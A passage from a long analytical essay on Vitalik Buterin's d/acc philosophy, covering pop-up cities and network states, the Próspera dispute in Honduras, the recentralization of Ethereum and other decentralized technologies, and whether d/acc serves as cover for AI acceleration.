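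Buterin first wrote about d/acc six months after Zuzalu closed. He made the link explicit later, in *d/acc*, where he argued that crypto communities would be good early users and test beds for defensive tools that work on groups instead of individuals, partly because they hold so many events and pop-ups. His example was Cursive, an app that lets two people see which interests they share while keeping the rest private. People used it in Chiang Mai, Thailand, at a gathering run by Edge City, a Zuzalu offshoot. A post about another offshoot, *zuzalu bringing the network state experiment to life* (2024), lists d/acc supporters among the groups spending that summer in the mountains of Georgia.

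The test-bed claim is plausible for software, since 200 patient enthusiasts can find a confusing button in an afternoon. It is much weaker for defense against disease, which Buterin also had in mind. Suppose half of a pop-up city's 200 residents live and work in filtered air, and the filters cut their risk of a respiratory infection over two months from 10 percent to 5. The organizers would expect about ten infections in one group and five in the other, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. An ordinary statistical test would miss the real effect roughly three times in four, even if the two groups never mixed. The residents are also unusually young and willing, so their habits would be poor evidence of whether a pensioner would keep a noisy filter running.

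### What happened to the pop-ups

Buterin reviewed the results in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (December 2025). He thinks pop-ups have found their niche, and he had heard that Edge City was covering its costs. But short rentals are expensive, and Edge City "is not cheap to attend". It is also hard to involve local people beyond selling food and renting out rooms, since few residents of a small country are interested in longevity or cryptography.

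Buterin also noticed that pop-ups tended to lose interest in two of their original goals, new forms of government and legal autonomy, because neither matters much at an event that lasts a month. Residents who dislike the organizers can hold their own event, as happened when Vitalia, a longevity offshoot, split in two. He worried that pop-ups were becoming shorter, smaller and more generic, and might end up as just a few more conferences.

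Zuzalu's residents went home after eight weeks and kept their passports, votes and tax obligations, which weakens the claim that it was the first step toward secession. A pop-up city needs less from its host government than a university does, and it affects politics in its residents' home countries less than an ordinary job abroad does.

### Where Buterin and Srinivasan disagree

Buterin had already criticized exit in *What do I think about network states?* (2022), a review he published a few days after Srinivasan's book came out. The review was friendly. He liked the idea of people trying out new rules on a small scale, so that proposals would succeed by working rather than by sounding good. But he had four worries, and political critics of exit share most of them.

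Buterin thought Srinivasan gave founders too much lasting power. A founder may be necessary at the start, but the idea of one person controlling something extremely large terrified Buterin, and he didn't think the freedom to leave was enough protection. He wanted ordinary members to gain more say automatically as a society grew.

He also feared that network states would serve only people who were rich or skilled enough to move. Dozens of countries were offering visas to digital nomads, but those visas did not help the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Exit is in principle a humane response to oppression, because it helps victims without starving or bombing their country, but in practice "nobody is there to take them". The only remedy Buterin could see was a form of voice, political work inside existing states to liberalize their immigration laws.

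His third worry was that exit can't protect freedom if everyone relies on it. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and he quoted Noah Smith's argument that crypto millionaires in Singapore or Puerto Rico still depended on strong states. Buterin imagined freedom-loving people learning to leave at the first sign of trouble, while militaristic governments demanded loyalty and overran whoever was left.

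The last worry was that outsiders could be harmed, because a hundred lightly regulated places would make dangerous research harder to stop. Buterin's partial answer was to use network states to help develop air filters, germicidal lamps, early detection of outbreaks and much faster vaccines. He wrote this sixteen months before he introduced d/acc, and these measures make up most of d/acc's program for biology. The passage is the best textual evidence for the critics' charge, because in it defensive technology makes a world of exit safe enough to live in. But Buterin immediately added that relying on defense alone would be unrealistic. He wanted international cooperation to ban some weapons, and didn't want network states to have absolute sovereignty.

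He suggested changing the plan so that members do not vote in proportion to their coins. He also suggested that a network state could give outsiders a formal role, for example by reserving 20 percent of its votes for randomly chosen residents of the host city or country. This would give those residents a say, though the other 80 percent could still outvote them on any issue.

Srinivasan gave feedback on a draft of Buterin's 2025 essay *Let a thousand societies bloom*, but Buterin still expected few new countries, because governments hardly ever give up land. He divided the field into "tribes", which experiment with culture, "hubs", the permanent buildings they use, and "zones", which experiment with rules inside an existing country. He compared tribes to the clubs, churches and local associations that stand between individuals and the state. People can join such groups without leaving their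 political community, and citizens have often learned to organize and make demands through them.

Other writers have moved further from statehood. *The Network State*, a page of notes from the Network Nations project, says that Primavera De Filippi and Felix Beer accepted Srinivasan's account of online communities but rejected his plan to give them territory and run them like startups. Gitcoin's *network nations building sovereignty without land* describes a proposal for "network societies", in which each person belongs to many overlapping communities. A nurse could vote in her town, belong to a union and help govern an online project without having to choose among them.

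### A zone in Honduras

Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, is an example of exit backed by legal power. An American company runs it under its own civil and commercial rules. Próspera isn't a d/acc project, though Vitalia held its first gathering there in early 2024. Buterin, in *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, mentions that it houses biotech startups selling treatments not yet available in the United States. Businesses there can replace much ordinary regulation with liability insurance, on the theory that an insurer will refuse to cover reckless ones. By late 2025 the zone itself ran the only insurer, so the theory had not been tested much.

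Hondurans had little say in Próspera's creation. In 2012 the country's Supreme Court struck down an early version of the law allowing such zones. Congress dismissed four of the judges who had voted against it and passed a new version the next year. An opposition candidate who had promised to end the zones later won the presidency, and Congress voted unanimously in April 2022 to repeal the law. That December the company behind Próspera filed an arbitration claim for up to $10.8 billion, around two thirds of the government's annual budget, arguing that Honduras had guaranteed the zone's legal framework for 50 years.

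When Buterin visited, about 100 people lived in Próspera, so the claim came to roughly $100 million per resident. The company was counting the value of a far larger city that it had expected to build. Honduras's Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in September 2024, but the tribunal let the case continue in February 2025, rejecting Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones, became president in January 2026, so the party that made the original promise now leads the government defending against the claim.

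Investors need some assurance that a new government won't seize what they have built. But a 50-year guarantee spans about a dozen elections, so in this case one group's exit limited what everyone else could change through politics. The Hondurans who vote in those elections also can't leave the arrangement as easily as the investors can.

Buterin leans toward the investors. He opposes letting a country suddenly "rugpull" a zone when the country's politics change, but suggests that each government be able to raise or lower a zone's privileges moderately. He notes that Próspera gives Honduras 12 percent of its tax revenue and has rules against expropriating land, and he found Hondurans among its leaders. He also thinks Próspera should ask local people what they want before a backlash comes. His compromise is sensible, but it would not help when voters or their representatives want no zone at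 all, as the Honduran Congress evidently did.

### Forest City and the freedom cities

Srinivasan's Network School is closer to a long pop-up than to Próspera. It opened in September 2024 in a hotel at Forest City, a mostly empty Chinese-built development in Malaysia, near Singapore. Members pay to live, exercise and study together, under Malaysian law and on Malaysian visas. Buterin counts it among the movement's permanent hubs, and it has hosted other groups' pop-ups. But he reports that many people from Zuzalu felt out of place there, even though the two communities' stated principles look similar. The network state movement and Buterin's circle therefore overlap only partly.

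The "freedom cities" are an American plan that depends on federal power. In March 2023 Donald Trump promised a contest to charter up to ten new cities on federal land. After he returned to office, a lobbying group with ties to Próspera pressed his administration and Congress to exempt such cities from many federal rules. Congress passed no law creating one in 2025. A freedom city would be a strange kind of exit, since its founders would rely on political allies in government for their land and exemptions.

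### The critics of the zone

The historian Quinn Slobodian wrote the fullest case against exit in *Crack-Up Capitalism*, published in the spring of 2023, months before the term d/acc was coined. He discusses Srinivasan, Peter Thiel and three generations of the Friedman family, from the economist Milton to Patri, who co-founded an institute for building cities at sea.

Slobodian argues that people who want capitalism without democracy don't have to abolish the nation state, because they can punch holes in it. He counts more than 5,400 special zones around the world, where investors escape some of the taxes, labor laws or regulations that apply outside. Governments create these zones and often pay for their roads and police. In his account, investors are escaping other people's claims on the state more than the state itself. One of his examples is Ciskei, a black "homeland" that apartheid South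 Africa declared independent. Free-market reformers cut its taxes, factory owners received subsidies, and the police suppressed unions.

Much of this fits Próspera. It fits a filter or an encrypted phone badly, since neither removes anything from voters' control. The argument applies to d/acc if its supporters treat the places where they test their tools as models for how everyone should live. A town that admits all its residents by application has no poor people it must house and no opponents it must persuade. Engineers who get used to such a place may find an ordinary council unbearable.

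Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, attacks what he calls technofascism. He lists Srinivasan with Elon Musk, Andreessen and Thiel, and accuses him of planning "an apartheid network state in the Bay Area". In a 2023 podcast, Srinivasan had imagined tech workers taking over parts of San Francisco, issuing access cards and keeping out their political opponents. Unlike Zuzalu, that plan would displace many people who already live there.

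But Srinivasan is a minor figure in Toscano's argument, which is mainly about Palantir, a company that supplies data software to armies, police and immigration agencies. In Bianet's *AI’s 'ontology layer' is being seamlessly integrated into colonial fascist rule*, Toscano says that even if the loudest executives disappeared, liberals and centrists would be ready to use the same systems. He worries that technology companies are merging with the state, which is nearly the opposite of leaving it.

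Buterin shares that fear. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* quotes his essay *Balance of power*, where he compares the exit politics of 2013 with technology executives' embrace of government in 2025. He much prefers the first, because he thinks companies and the state should check each other. In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, he goes further, claiming that building zones is a substitute for taking over countries and that people who start such projects visibly lose interest in national power. He would rather have a radical try out a strict society on volunteers than impose it on a nation.

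His evidence is personal experience, and there are clear counterexamples. Thiel has financed a fund that invested in Próspera and has also spent millions on American election campaigns. The lobbyists for freedom cities want both zones and influence in Washington. Buterin himself mentions Praxis, a group that set out to build a new Mediterranean city and seems to have switched to American military technology. Rich people can combine exit with power over the state, much as the Wallenbergs' ability to leave gave them influence at home.

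### What leaving can do for those who stay

The history of exit gives supporters a better argument. In the summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Under Hirschman's original theory, this should have calmed the country because the most discontented people were leaving. Instead, crowds protested in Leipzig, and some chanted that they were staying. Hirschman wrote in 1993 that exit and voice had reinforced each other, because so many people left so publicly that those who remained saw how weak the government was.

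Exit also protects people who cannot change their community through politics, such as a small religious minority that may lose every vote however long it argues its case. Buterin hopes that zones with easier entry would give more such people somewhere to go, and suggests judging applicants by their work history or by who will vouch for them instead of by nationality. This would be fairer to a well-connected Indian engineer, but it would do less for a refugee who has no degree or contacts and who needs a safe country more.

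Shenzhen is a famous example of how experiments can inform reform. China made it a special economic zone in 1980 and later extended many of its market policies to the rest of the country. The national government ran that experiment and could copy what worked. Pop-up cities have no such connection to lawmakers, and by Buterin's own account they have mostly stopped experimenting with government. Their members have also chosen the rules in advance, so even if a sugar-free town made its residents healthier, a health minister would not know how a sugar ban would affect people who had never wanted one.

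### Two models of a free society

D/acc's core program doesn't require anyone to leave their political community. A vaccine recipe, a germicidal lamp or a secure operating system works where people already live. Cheap defense even gives people less reason to move, since they can protect themselves at home. Most of d/acc's tools would be worth having without pop-up cities, and few of the people who benefit from a filter in a school will ever go to a pop-up city.

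The philosophy behind the program is more divided. Buterin gives two examples of freedom protected by mountains, Switzerland and Zomia. The Swiss gained it by staying where they were and building a shared government, while the people of Zomia, in James C. Scott's account, were largely descended from runaways who had left the lowland kingdoms to escape taxes, conscription and slavery. Buterin admires both and doesn't say which a d/acc society should resemble.

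Buterin's practical choices also give evidence for both sides. He wants liability laws, a system of international signatures for pausing AI chips, and easier immigration, all of which require governments. He has also put his own money and two months of his life into a resort gathering of people who mostly agreed with him. The sums and the time were small, and there is no sign that the gathering kept anyone from joining a political campaign. Critics would have a stronger case if d/acc's supporters began moving to zones permanently, or if its funders started paying for territory instead of research.

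After visiting many of these projects, Buterin concluded that building real ties with local people means "coming back to a place for years". Hirschman would have called this commitment loyalty, and a two-month stay is too short to test that part of the program.

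## Do decentralized technologies stay decentralized?

People who commit to a decentralized system for years need it to stay decentralized for that long, and the internet's history gives them reason to worry. Email, the web and cryptocurrency all began as networks that anyone could help run, but a few companies came to handle much of the traffic on each. If d/acc's tools recentralize in the same way, Buterin's political argument will fail even if every tool works, because a few actors will own the defenses.

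The critics who have studied recentralization most closely wrote about cryptocurrency, the web and online communities, not d/acc. Their findings apply directly to Ethereum, whose values Buterin wants d/acc to extend, but only by analogy to d/acc technologies such as air filters.

### Why control returns to a few

The best-known explanation is convenience. In *My first impressions of web3* (2022), Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the encrypted messenger Signal, described building two apps and a digital collectible to test "web3", the plan to rebuild the web on blockchains. He thinks people, even engineers, "do not want to run their own servers". A phone can't realistically hold Ethereum's ledger, so an app has to get the ledger's contents from a server. Almost all apps relied on one of two companies, Infura and Alchemy, for this data, and none of them checked it. He also thinks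 companies win because they can change faster than a shared protocol. Email was still unencrypted after thirty years, while WhatsApp encrypted everyone's messages within a year.

Network effects also cause centralization. Buyers go where the sellers are, so most of the trade in tokens like his collectible had gathered on one marketplace, OpenSea. *Another Layer Of Centralization* (DSHR blog, 2022) quotes his account of OpenSea removing the collectible without explanation. It also vanished from his wallet, because the wallet software relied on OpenSea to list what he owned. The blockchain still recorded him as the owner, but hardly anyone would have looked there.

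The programmer André Staltz objected, correctly, that some people do want to run servers. But if one person in a hundred runs one, the other ninety-nine still depend on somebody else's. According to Fortune (2022), Buterin replied that the criticism was correct about the present but missed where blockchains were going. Since late 2022, programs such as Helios have achieved part of what he hoped for by letting an ordinary device check a provider's answers cryptographically, though most users still rely on their wallet's defaults.

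Economies of scale also favor large operators. In staking, people lock up coins for the right to add blocks and earn rewards. *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, explains that the costs of staking are mostly fixed, so larger stakers keep a larger share of what they earn. To take invented numbers, suppose that staking costs $500 a year and pays 3 percent. Someone staking $50,000 earns 2 percent after costs, while someone staking $50 million earns almost the full 3 percent. A service that takes a tenth of the rewards leaves its customers 2.7 percent, so anyone with less than about $167,000 earns more by handing their coins to the service.

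Specialist knowledge matters most in emergencies. The BIS argues that nobody can write code for every contingency, so a person or group has to decide how to respond to unexpected events. In *Deconstructing “Decentralization”* (2019), the legal scholar Angela Walch describes how Bitcoin developers learned in September 2018 of a bug that could have let someone create coins beyond the promised limit of 21 million. Fewer than a dozen people decided to announce only a less serious part of the problem until others had installed the fix. One large mining pool upgraded within 20 minutes of hearing from them.

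Walch objects to the word "decentralized", not to their decision, which may have saved the currency. Her objection is that people use the word both for a record stored on many computers and for power so widely spread that nobody is accountable for it. Bitcoin's record was stored on many computers that week, but the power to rescue it wasn't widely spread. Miners were free to refuse the repair, as she acknowledges, but they couldn't judge it properly without knowing what it was for.

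Investors also add pressure to centralize. For *Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters*, Winecoff and Lenhard (2023) interviewed 21 people who worked on blockchain projects and eight who invested in them. Many sincerely wanted to spread power, but they said this was difficult because projects had to develop quickly, investors and users had conflicting interests, and projects were seeking customers who didn't care about decentralization. Most of the 29 worked in North America, and the interviews took place during the 2022 crypto crash, which may have made people unusually frank or gloomy.

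Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, blames the default settings of online software. He contrasts online groups with his mother's garden club, which has bylaws and elected officers. On most platforms, whoever starts a group has complete power over it, and members who object can only complain or leave. He calls this "implicit feudalism", and in his book *Governable Spaces* (2024) he argues that it weakens people's democratic habits elsewhere. In an earlier essay he warned that decentralizing one part of a system can concentrate power in another, which closely fits Ethereum's recent history.

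### Who builds the blocks

Two measures help track such shifts. The "Nakamoto coefficient", which Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed in 2017, is the smallest number of actors who together control more than half of some part of a system. In their table, which DSHR (2024) reproduces, Ethereum scored 3 for mining, 2 for developers and 1 for the software that people ran. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of each actor's percentage share. It reaches 10,000 when one actor has everything, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

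Suppose four companies have shares of 45, 35, 10 and 10 percent. No company has half the market alone, but the largest two together have 80 percent, so the first measure is 2. The index is 45² + 35² + 10² + 10² = 3,450, about the same as for a market with three equal companies. If the two small companies turned out to have the same owner, the index would rise to 3,650, but the first measure would stay at 2. Calculating either measure requires knowing who owns what, which is often hard to find out on a blockchain.

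Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. The order of transactions in a block is worth money, since a trader who gets in first can profit from a price difference. Finding the most profitable order takes skill and fast machines, which would have given large stakers an advantage over small ones. Ethereum's developers therefore encouraged proposer-builder separation, in which specialized builders assemble blocks and bid to have them included, and the staker whose turn it is to propose a block accepts the highest bid. A small staker can now earn as much from a block as a large one, but block building has become very concentrated.

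The figures below for 2022 and September 2024 come from *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026). Öz, Sui and colleagues studied six months of the auctions between those dates. The last row uses about a day's blocks from Rated's *PBS Landscape*, a live dashboard. Where a source gives only some of the shares, the measures are limits calculated from those shares.

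| Period | Builders' shares | Fewest builders with over half | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | None above 20% | At least 3 | At most 2,000 |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Top three: 80% | 1 or 2 | At least 2,133 |
| September 2024 | Top two: 87.7% | 1 or 2 | At least 3,846 |
| One day, about June 2026 | 50.6%, 29.9%, 15.5% and several tiny ones | 1 | 3,695 |

The largest builder, Titan, is close to half by other counts too: Talos' *State of the Network 356* gives it 47.6 percent.

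Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why this had happened. They scanned every Ethereum transaction from September 2023 through August 2025 and sorted them into 164,249 streams, according to the program each transaction used. They then looked for streams that favored particular builders more than the builders' size would explain. If a stream divides its payments among builders in shares *p*ᵢ, and the builders' shares of the whole market are *q*ᵢ, the difference is

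*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

With a base-2 logarithm, a stream that pays only a builder with half the market scores 1. A stream that pays only a builder with 5 percent of the market scores about 4.3, because that is much less likely to happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues weighted the scores by the money involved so that tiny streams wouldn't score high by chance. Just 75 exclusive streams accounted for 71 percent of builders' revenue from trading.

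These arrangements helped the leaders get established. Traders prefer a builder who wins often, and a builder needs traders' orders to win. Later, the leaders' market shares stopped correlating with their exclusive revenue, which suggests they no longer needed it to stay ahead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the auction's design leads to concentration by rewarding size and private information. Correlations can't prove this, but a failed attempt to reverse the trend supports it.

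As part of that attempt, Titan's main rival, Beaverbuild, joined BuilderNet, a system that several operators run together. Greenfield, an investment firm with a stake in Titan's parent company, reports that many of Beaverbuild's best customers then moved to Titan, which could offer them speed and custom service. Greenfield also estimates that Titan takes 80 to 85 percent of the surplus that builders earn, though it builds only about half the blocks. If that is right, the shares in the table understate Titan's lead.

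Developers are preparing two remedies. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, writes the auction into Ethereum's rules. This would remove the need for relays, the trusted go-betweens that now pass blocks from builders to proposers, but it leaves the builders in place. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* reports that developers expect to launch the upgrade in late January or early February 2027. A later change called FOCIL would make it harder for builders to leave out valid transactions. But according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), some developers now want to drop FOCIL so they can work on protection against quantum computers. Both projects are defensive, and the same small group of experts has to choose between them. In late November, they put off the decision.

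### What the sanctions did

US sanctions in August 2022 tested whether this concentration matters. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where ether came from, and several relays and builders began leaving out its transactions. By November 21, relays that promised to filter such transactions were handling about 79 percent of blocks, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. That figure includes all blocks from those relays, many of which had no sanctioned transactions to leave out.

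Filtering on this scale delays a transaction but doesn't stop it. If 79 percent of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits about five blocks on average, or just under a minute. Wahrstätter and colleagues measured the delays and found that the affected transactions took 85 percent longer on average to be included after the new system arrived. A minority of willing builders was enough to keep Tornado Cash usable. But if most stakers had also refused to build on blocks that contained these transactions, those blocks would have dropped out of the ledger.

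The share later fell, partly because other relays gained ground. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes that Ultrasound, the largest relay, does not filter. BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026) puts filtering at around 30 percent of relayed blocks, which would mean an average wait of about 17 seconds. BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services and doesn't explain how it got this figure, so the figure is only a rough guide. The Treasury also lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, after losing in court, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Ethereum and how much from the American legal system.

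### Stakers, software and servers

Staking has become somewhat less concentrated. Lido, the largest staking service, held nearly a third of all staked ether in 2023 and about a quarter by late 2025, according to analysts who trace deposits to known addresses. Anyone who controls more than a third can stop the network from finalizing its ledger. Lido has also given its depositors the power to delay decisions by holders of its voting token. Large crypto services rarely give users a say in decisions as well as the freedom to leave. The exchange Coinbase, which disclosed in early 2025 that it ran about 11 percent of the total, offers its customers no such power.

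The record on software is mixed. The Prysm program's share of the network, whose decline Buterin cited as a success for coordinated effort, kept falling, to about a fifth. This limited the damage in December 2025, when a fault in Prysm disabled many of the machines running it. Participation fell to about 75 percent, still above the two thirds that Ethereum needs to finalize. But by then another program, Lighthouse, was running on more than half of the machines that the research firm MigaLabs could detect, and the same fault in Lighthouse would have stopped the network from finalizing. For Geth, which processes the transactions themselves, estimates fell from about 84 percent in January 2024 to between 40 and 60 percent in 2025, depending on the source. Stakers moved after a fault in a smaller rival showed them how much they could lose if Geth failed.

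Hosting has changed less. In 2022 the research company Messari found that about two thirds of Ethereum's nodes, the computers that keep copies of the ledger, were in data centers, and that Amazon hosted around half of those, or about a third of all nodes. After an Amazon outage in October 2025, press reports put Amazon's share at a little over a third. Ethereum kept running through the outage, but Infura had trouble, and some people who used its sister product, the MetaMask wallet, saw balances of zero. Their money was safe because thousands of nodes still had a record of it, but they had no easy way to reach those nodes.

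### Votes that follow coins

Many blockchain projects let token holders vote on how the project is run, usually with one vote per token. In 2022 the analysis company Chainalysis examined ten such projects and found that fewer than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power. Such counts treat each wallet as one person. This overstates concentration when an exchange's wallet holds tokens for thousands of customers, and understates it when one investor has many wallets.

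Low turnout makes large holdings even more powerful. In July 2024 a group of traders bought enough votes in Compound, a lending service, to award themselves control of tokens worth about $24 million. They won under the service's existing rules, with 52 percent of the votes cast, and gave the tokens up only after a public outcry and bargaining.

A service can also have parts that token holders' votes do not control. In December 2025, token holders in Aave, another lending service, learned that certain fees from its website were going to Aave Labs, the company that had built it, instead of to their common treasury. A proposal to transfer the brand and the website's address to the token holders failed, with about 55 percent against and 41 percent abstaining. Even if the tokens had been distributed equally, their holders would not have owned the website. Gaps like this are why Schneider asks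 people to say exactly which part of a system is decentralized.

### AI networks and social networks

Bittensor, the best-known decentralized AI network, pays people in tokens for providing AI models and for judging each other's work. Lui and Sun analyzed the public records of its 64 active subnetworks in 2025 and found that holdings and rewards were heavily concentrated. Rewards were also much more closely tied to the size of a participant's stake than to the quality of their work. Lui and Sun work for a rival project, though others can check the records they used. When thieves stole about $8 million from Bittensor users in July 2024, the foundation behind the network halted all transactions, which protected users but also showed that a single organization could do this.

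Training a model over the internet is a harder test, because the computers must constantly exchange data. Prime Intellect, a company founded to promote decentralized training, managed it in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a small language model trained on machines lent by 30 contributors on three continents. When the company wanted a more capable model a year later, it trained the much larger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 chips, starting from a Chinese company's open model.

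Federated social networks, in which many separately run servers exchange posts, have followed a similar course. He et al. tracked 136,009 people who moved to Mastodon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Mastodon then had thousands of servers, but about 96 percent of these people joined the largest quarter of them. Bluesky, a newer network, lets people move their accounts to other servers, but in 2025 nearly all of its roughly 40 million accounts were on company-run servers. That August, Bluesky blocked its app in Mississippi over a state law on age checks. Other apps built on the same protocol still worked there, so the network's openness helped the few people who knew about it.

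### What has stayed open

Decentralization does not always fail. Anyone can still set up a website or an email server without permission, though large providers may treat mail from an unknown server as spam. Linux, an open-source operating system, runs on all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Companies employ many of its main programmers, but none of them can stop the others from using it.

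The right to copy software also restrains whoever controls it. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, stopped offering new versions under an open-source license. Within days, developers backed by Amazon, Google and others started a free copy called Valkey, and about a year later Redis restored an open license. Few users could have done this alone, but they benefited because some powerful companies could copy the code and leave. Leaving is much harder when the valuable part of a technology is a network of people.

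Let's Encrypt shows that concentration can even help encryption spread. It gives websites free certificates, which they need for encrypted connections. Before it opened to the public in 2015, fewer than 40 percent of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted, and within ten years about 80 percent were. The American nonprofit that runs the service has become the world's largest certificate issuer. However, it made its method an open standard, so websites can easily switch to another issuer.

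Signal is more centralized than that. One nonprofit runs the only servers the app can use. But messages are encrypted on the sender's phone, and the servers keep almost nothing. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records in 2021, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. A central operator therefore protects users well if it has designed the service so that it can't read their messages and has little data to disclose. But encryption doesn't prevent outages, and the Amazon outage that disrupted Infura also knocked out Signal for many people.

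Marlinspike concluded that people will not run servers, so engineers should spread trust without trying to spread the machines. Belshaw's *Signal's CEO on 'web3'* quotes his worry that distributed systems make software more complicated, when changing people's relationship to technology probably requires making software easier to create. He was defending his own design, but Signal's record supports him. In Unchained's *Why Decentralization Isn't as Important as You Think*, a crypto investor makes a related argument, that Satoshi decentralized Bitcoin so it would survive, because governments and others kept shutting down earlier forms of internet money. On this view, a project should decentralize whatever an opponent could use against its users and need not decentralize the rest.

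### Sanctuary technologies

Buterin has moved some way toward this view. In his post of March 3, 2026, he admitted Ethereum's "very limited role" in improving people's lives. He also rejected the suggestion that Ethereum should be only a financial system, arguing that better finance would do little about surveillance, war or corporate power.

He proposed viewing Ethereum as one of many "sanctuary technologies". In a passage quoted in Blockchain Commons' *Sanctuary Exodus*, he defined these as free, open-source tools for living and working together that are robust "to outside pressures". He no longer expected Ethereum to remake the world. The aim was to lower the stakes of political conflict, so that winners could not gain total control over other people and losers would not be completely crushed. Later that month he endorsed a new mandate for the Ethereum Foundation and wrote that the network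 must strive to pass a "walkaway test", which asks whether a system would keep working if its maintainers left.

Buterin's examples of liberating technology were Starlink's satellite internet, AI models that people run on their own computers, Signal and Community Notes. Only the AI models work without a central operator. Musk controls the companies behind Starlink and Community Notes, and in 2022 he used that control to refuse a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Buterin had used satellite internet in Ukraine as his model of resilient infrastructure. By his own examples, a technology can do a lot for freedom without being decentralized, but its users may have to accept somebody else's judgment at a critical moment.

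### Filters, testers and solar panels

Most d/acc hardware should resist recentralization better than Ethereum has. An air filter doesn't become more useful when the neighbors buy the same brand, and its maker can't switch it off after selling it. Manufacturing may still become concentrated. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had more than 80 percent of world capacity at every main stage of making solar panels. An embargo would stop a village from buying new panels, but the ones on its roofs would keep working for decades.

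Decentralized technology can come under central control when it is connected to the internet. In November 2024, some solar inverters, which turn a panel's output into usable current, stopped working in the United States during a dispute between their Chinese manufacturer and an American distributor. Although the owners had panels on their own roofs, a distant company could still cut off their power.

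The pocket air tester in Buterin's story about 2042 would be more exposed to centralization. Its owner would have to trust updates written by someone else. Among services that recommend safe venues, the one with the most readings would give the best advice and attract still more users. Cryptography can keep the readings private, but it can't stop one company from running the only service worth joining. Digital identity has the same problem, since websites will prefer whichever credential most of their visitors already have.

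Some remedies are fairly easy if designers adopt them early. A testing device can accept updates from several laboratories and keep detecting known viruses when it is offline, and users can have the right to move their data to another service. Some central control is still useful in biosecurity, because a public health agency may need to withdraw a faulty update quickly. D/acc's funders could apply the walkaway test before paying for a product by disconnecting it from its maker's servers for a month and seeing what still works.

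## Does it serve as cover for AI acceleration and deregulation?

It is hard to tell whether someone who promises defensive technology cares about defense. An AI company that wants to release a powerful model sooner, or to avoid a new law, can always argue that defenders need the model urgently. Critics object that d/acc makes this argument respectable, and so helps the kind of acceleration it was supposed to improve on.

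No prominent critic has developed this charge against d/acc by name. People who voice similar suspicions usually write about AI companies' safety claims in general, and the AI safety researchers who name d/acc mostly argue that it won't be enough.

The charge could mean that d/acc's proponents intend it as cover, that other people use it as cover, or that it speeds up dangerous AI regardless of intent. To show intent, a critic would need private statements, or a record of proponents dropping defense whenever it got in the way of speed. To show use, a critic would only need examples of companies or lobbyists invoking d/acc to excuse a release or oppose a rule, even if every d/acc supporter were sincere. The effect on AI is the hardest to show, because it requires an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without d/acc.

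### What Buterin wanted

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin told accelerationists that d/acc is "a subspecies of e/acc", only more selective and intentional. This proves little, since he told solarpunks much the same about their philosophy. The passage just before it, about how to reach the people who build AI, is more useful to a critic. Buterin observed that the safety movement told these people to stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes, which naturally appealed to them more. He thought a message telling them to build profitable things, but choose them carefully, "may be a winner".

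Buterin chose the message partly because AI developers would like it, and a cynic could call it permission to carry on. But he also asked them to build tools that involve a person at each step, instead of AIs that act on their own. The industry has largely done the opposite. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes coding models that can work autonomously for hours or even days. If developers accept the encouragement and ignore the conditions, the message helps acceleration even though Buterin meant the conditions seriously.

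Buterin showed a draft of *My techno-optimism* to people on both sides of the debate over AI acceleration. Among the reviewers he thanks is Sriram Krishnan, who was then a partner at Andreessen's firm and later advised Donald Trump's White House on AI. He also thanks Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety work, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares is among the strongest opponents of building superintelligence, so he would have been a strange choice of reviewer if the essay were meant as cover for acceleration.

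Buterin's conduct since then is better evidence that d/acc is not cover. In 2025 he complained about people who call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and he has kept arguing against undirected acceleration. If d/acc were cover, he would have good reason to keep quiet when defense and speed conflict.

Buterin has also kept his distance from the arms industry. In 2023 Unchained noted his strong dislike of the accelerationists' enthusiasm for military technology, which he thought depended on trusting the dominant power to be reliably on the right side. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded broad access to Anthropic's models, but Anthropic refused to let it use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. DL News' *Vitalik Buterin backs Anthropic in White House clash* reports that Buterin urged the company not to back down and called its position conservative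 and "not even anti-military". Anthropic kept its position, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as it had threatened to do.

In November 2026 Buterin went further and defended a slowdown. Voters in ten states had just decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, most of which proposed limits on building them. According to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he argued that because algorithms keep improving, today's data centers will be able to do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could have done in two. The delay would therefore be short, and people could use it to secure computers and prepare for biological threats. Science would lose much less than a year for every year that AI slowed down, since a shortage of AI is only one of the things holding research back. If Buterin is right about algorithms, limits on data centers would delay AI less than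 their supporters may hope, but it would still be odd for a secret accelerationist to argue for a slowdown.

The evidence therefore counts heavily against bad intent on Buterin's part. It says less about other people who use the name.

### A label anyone can borrow

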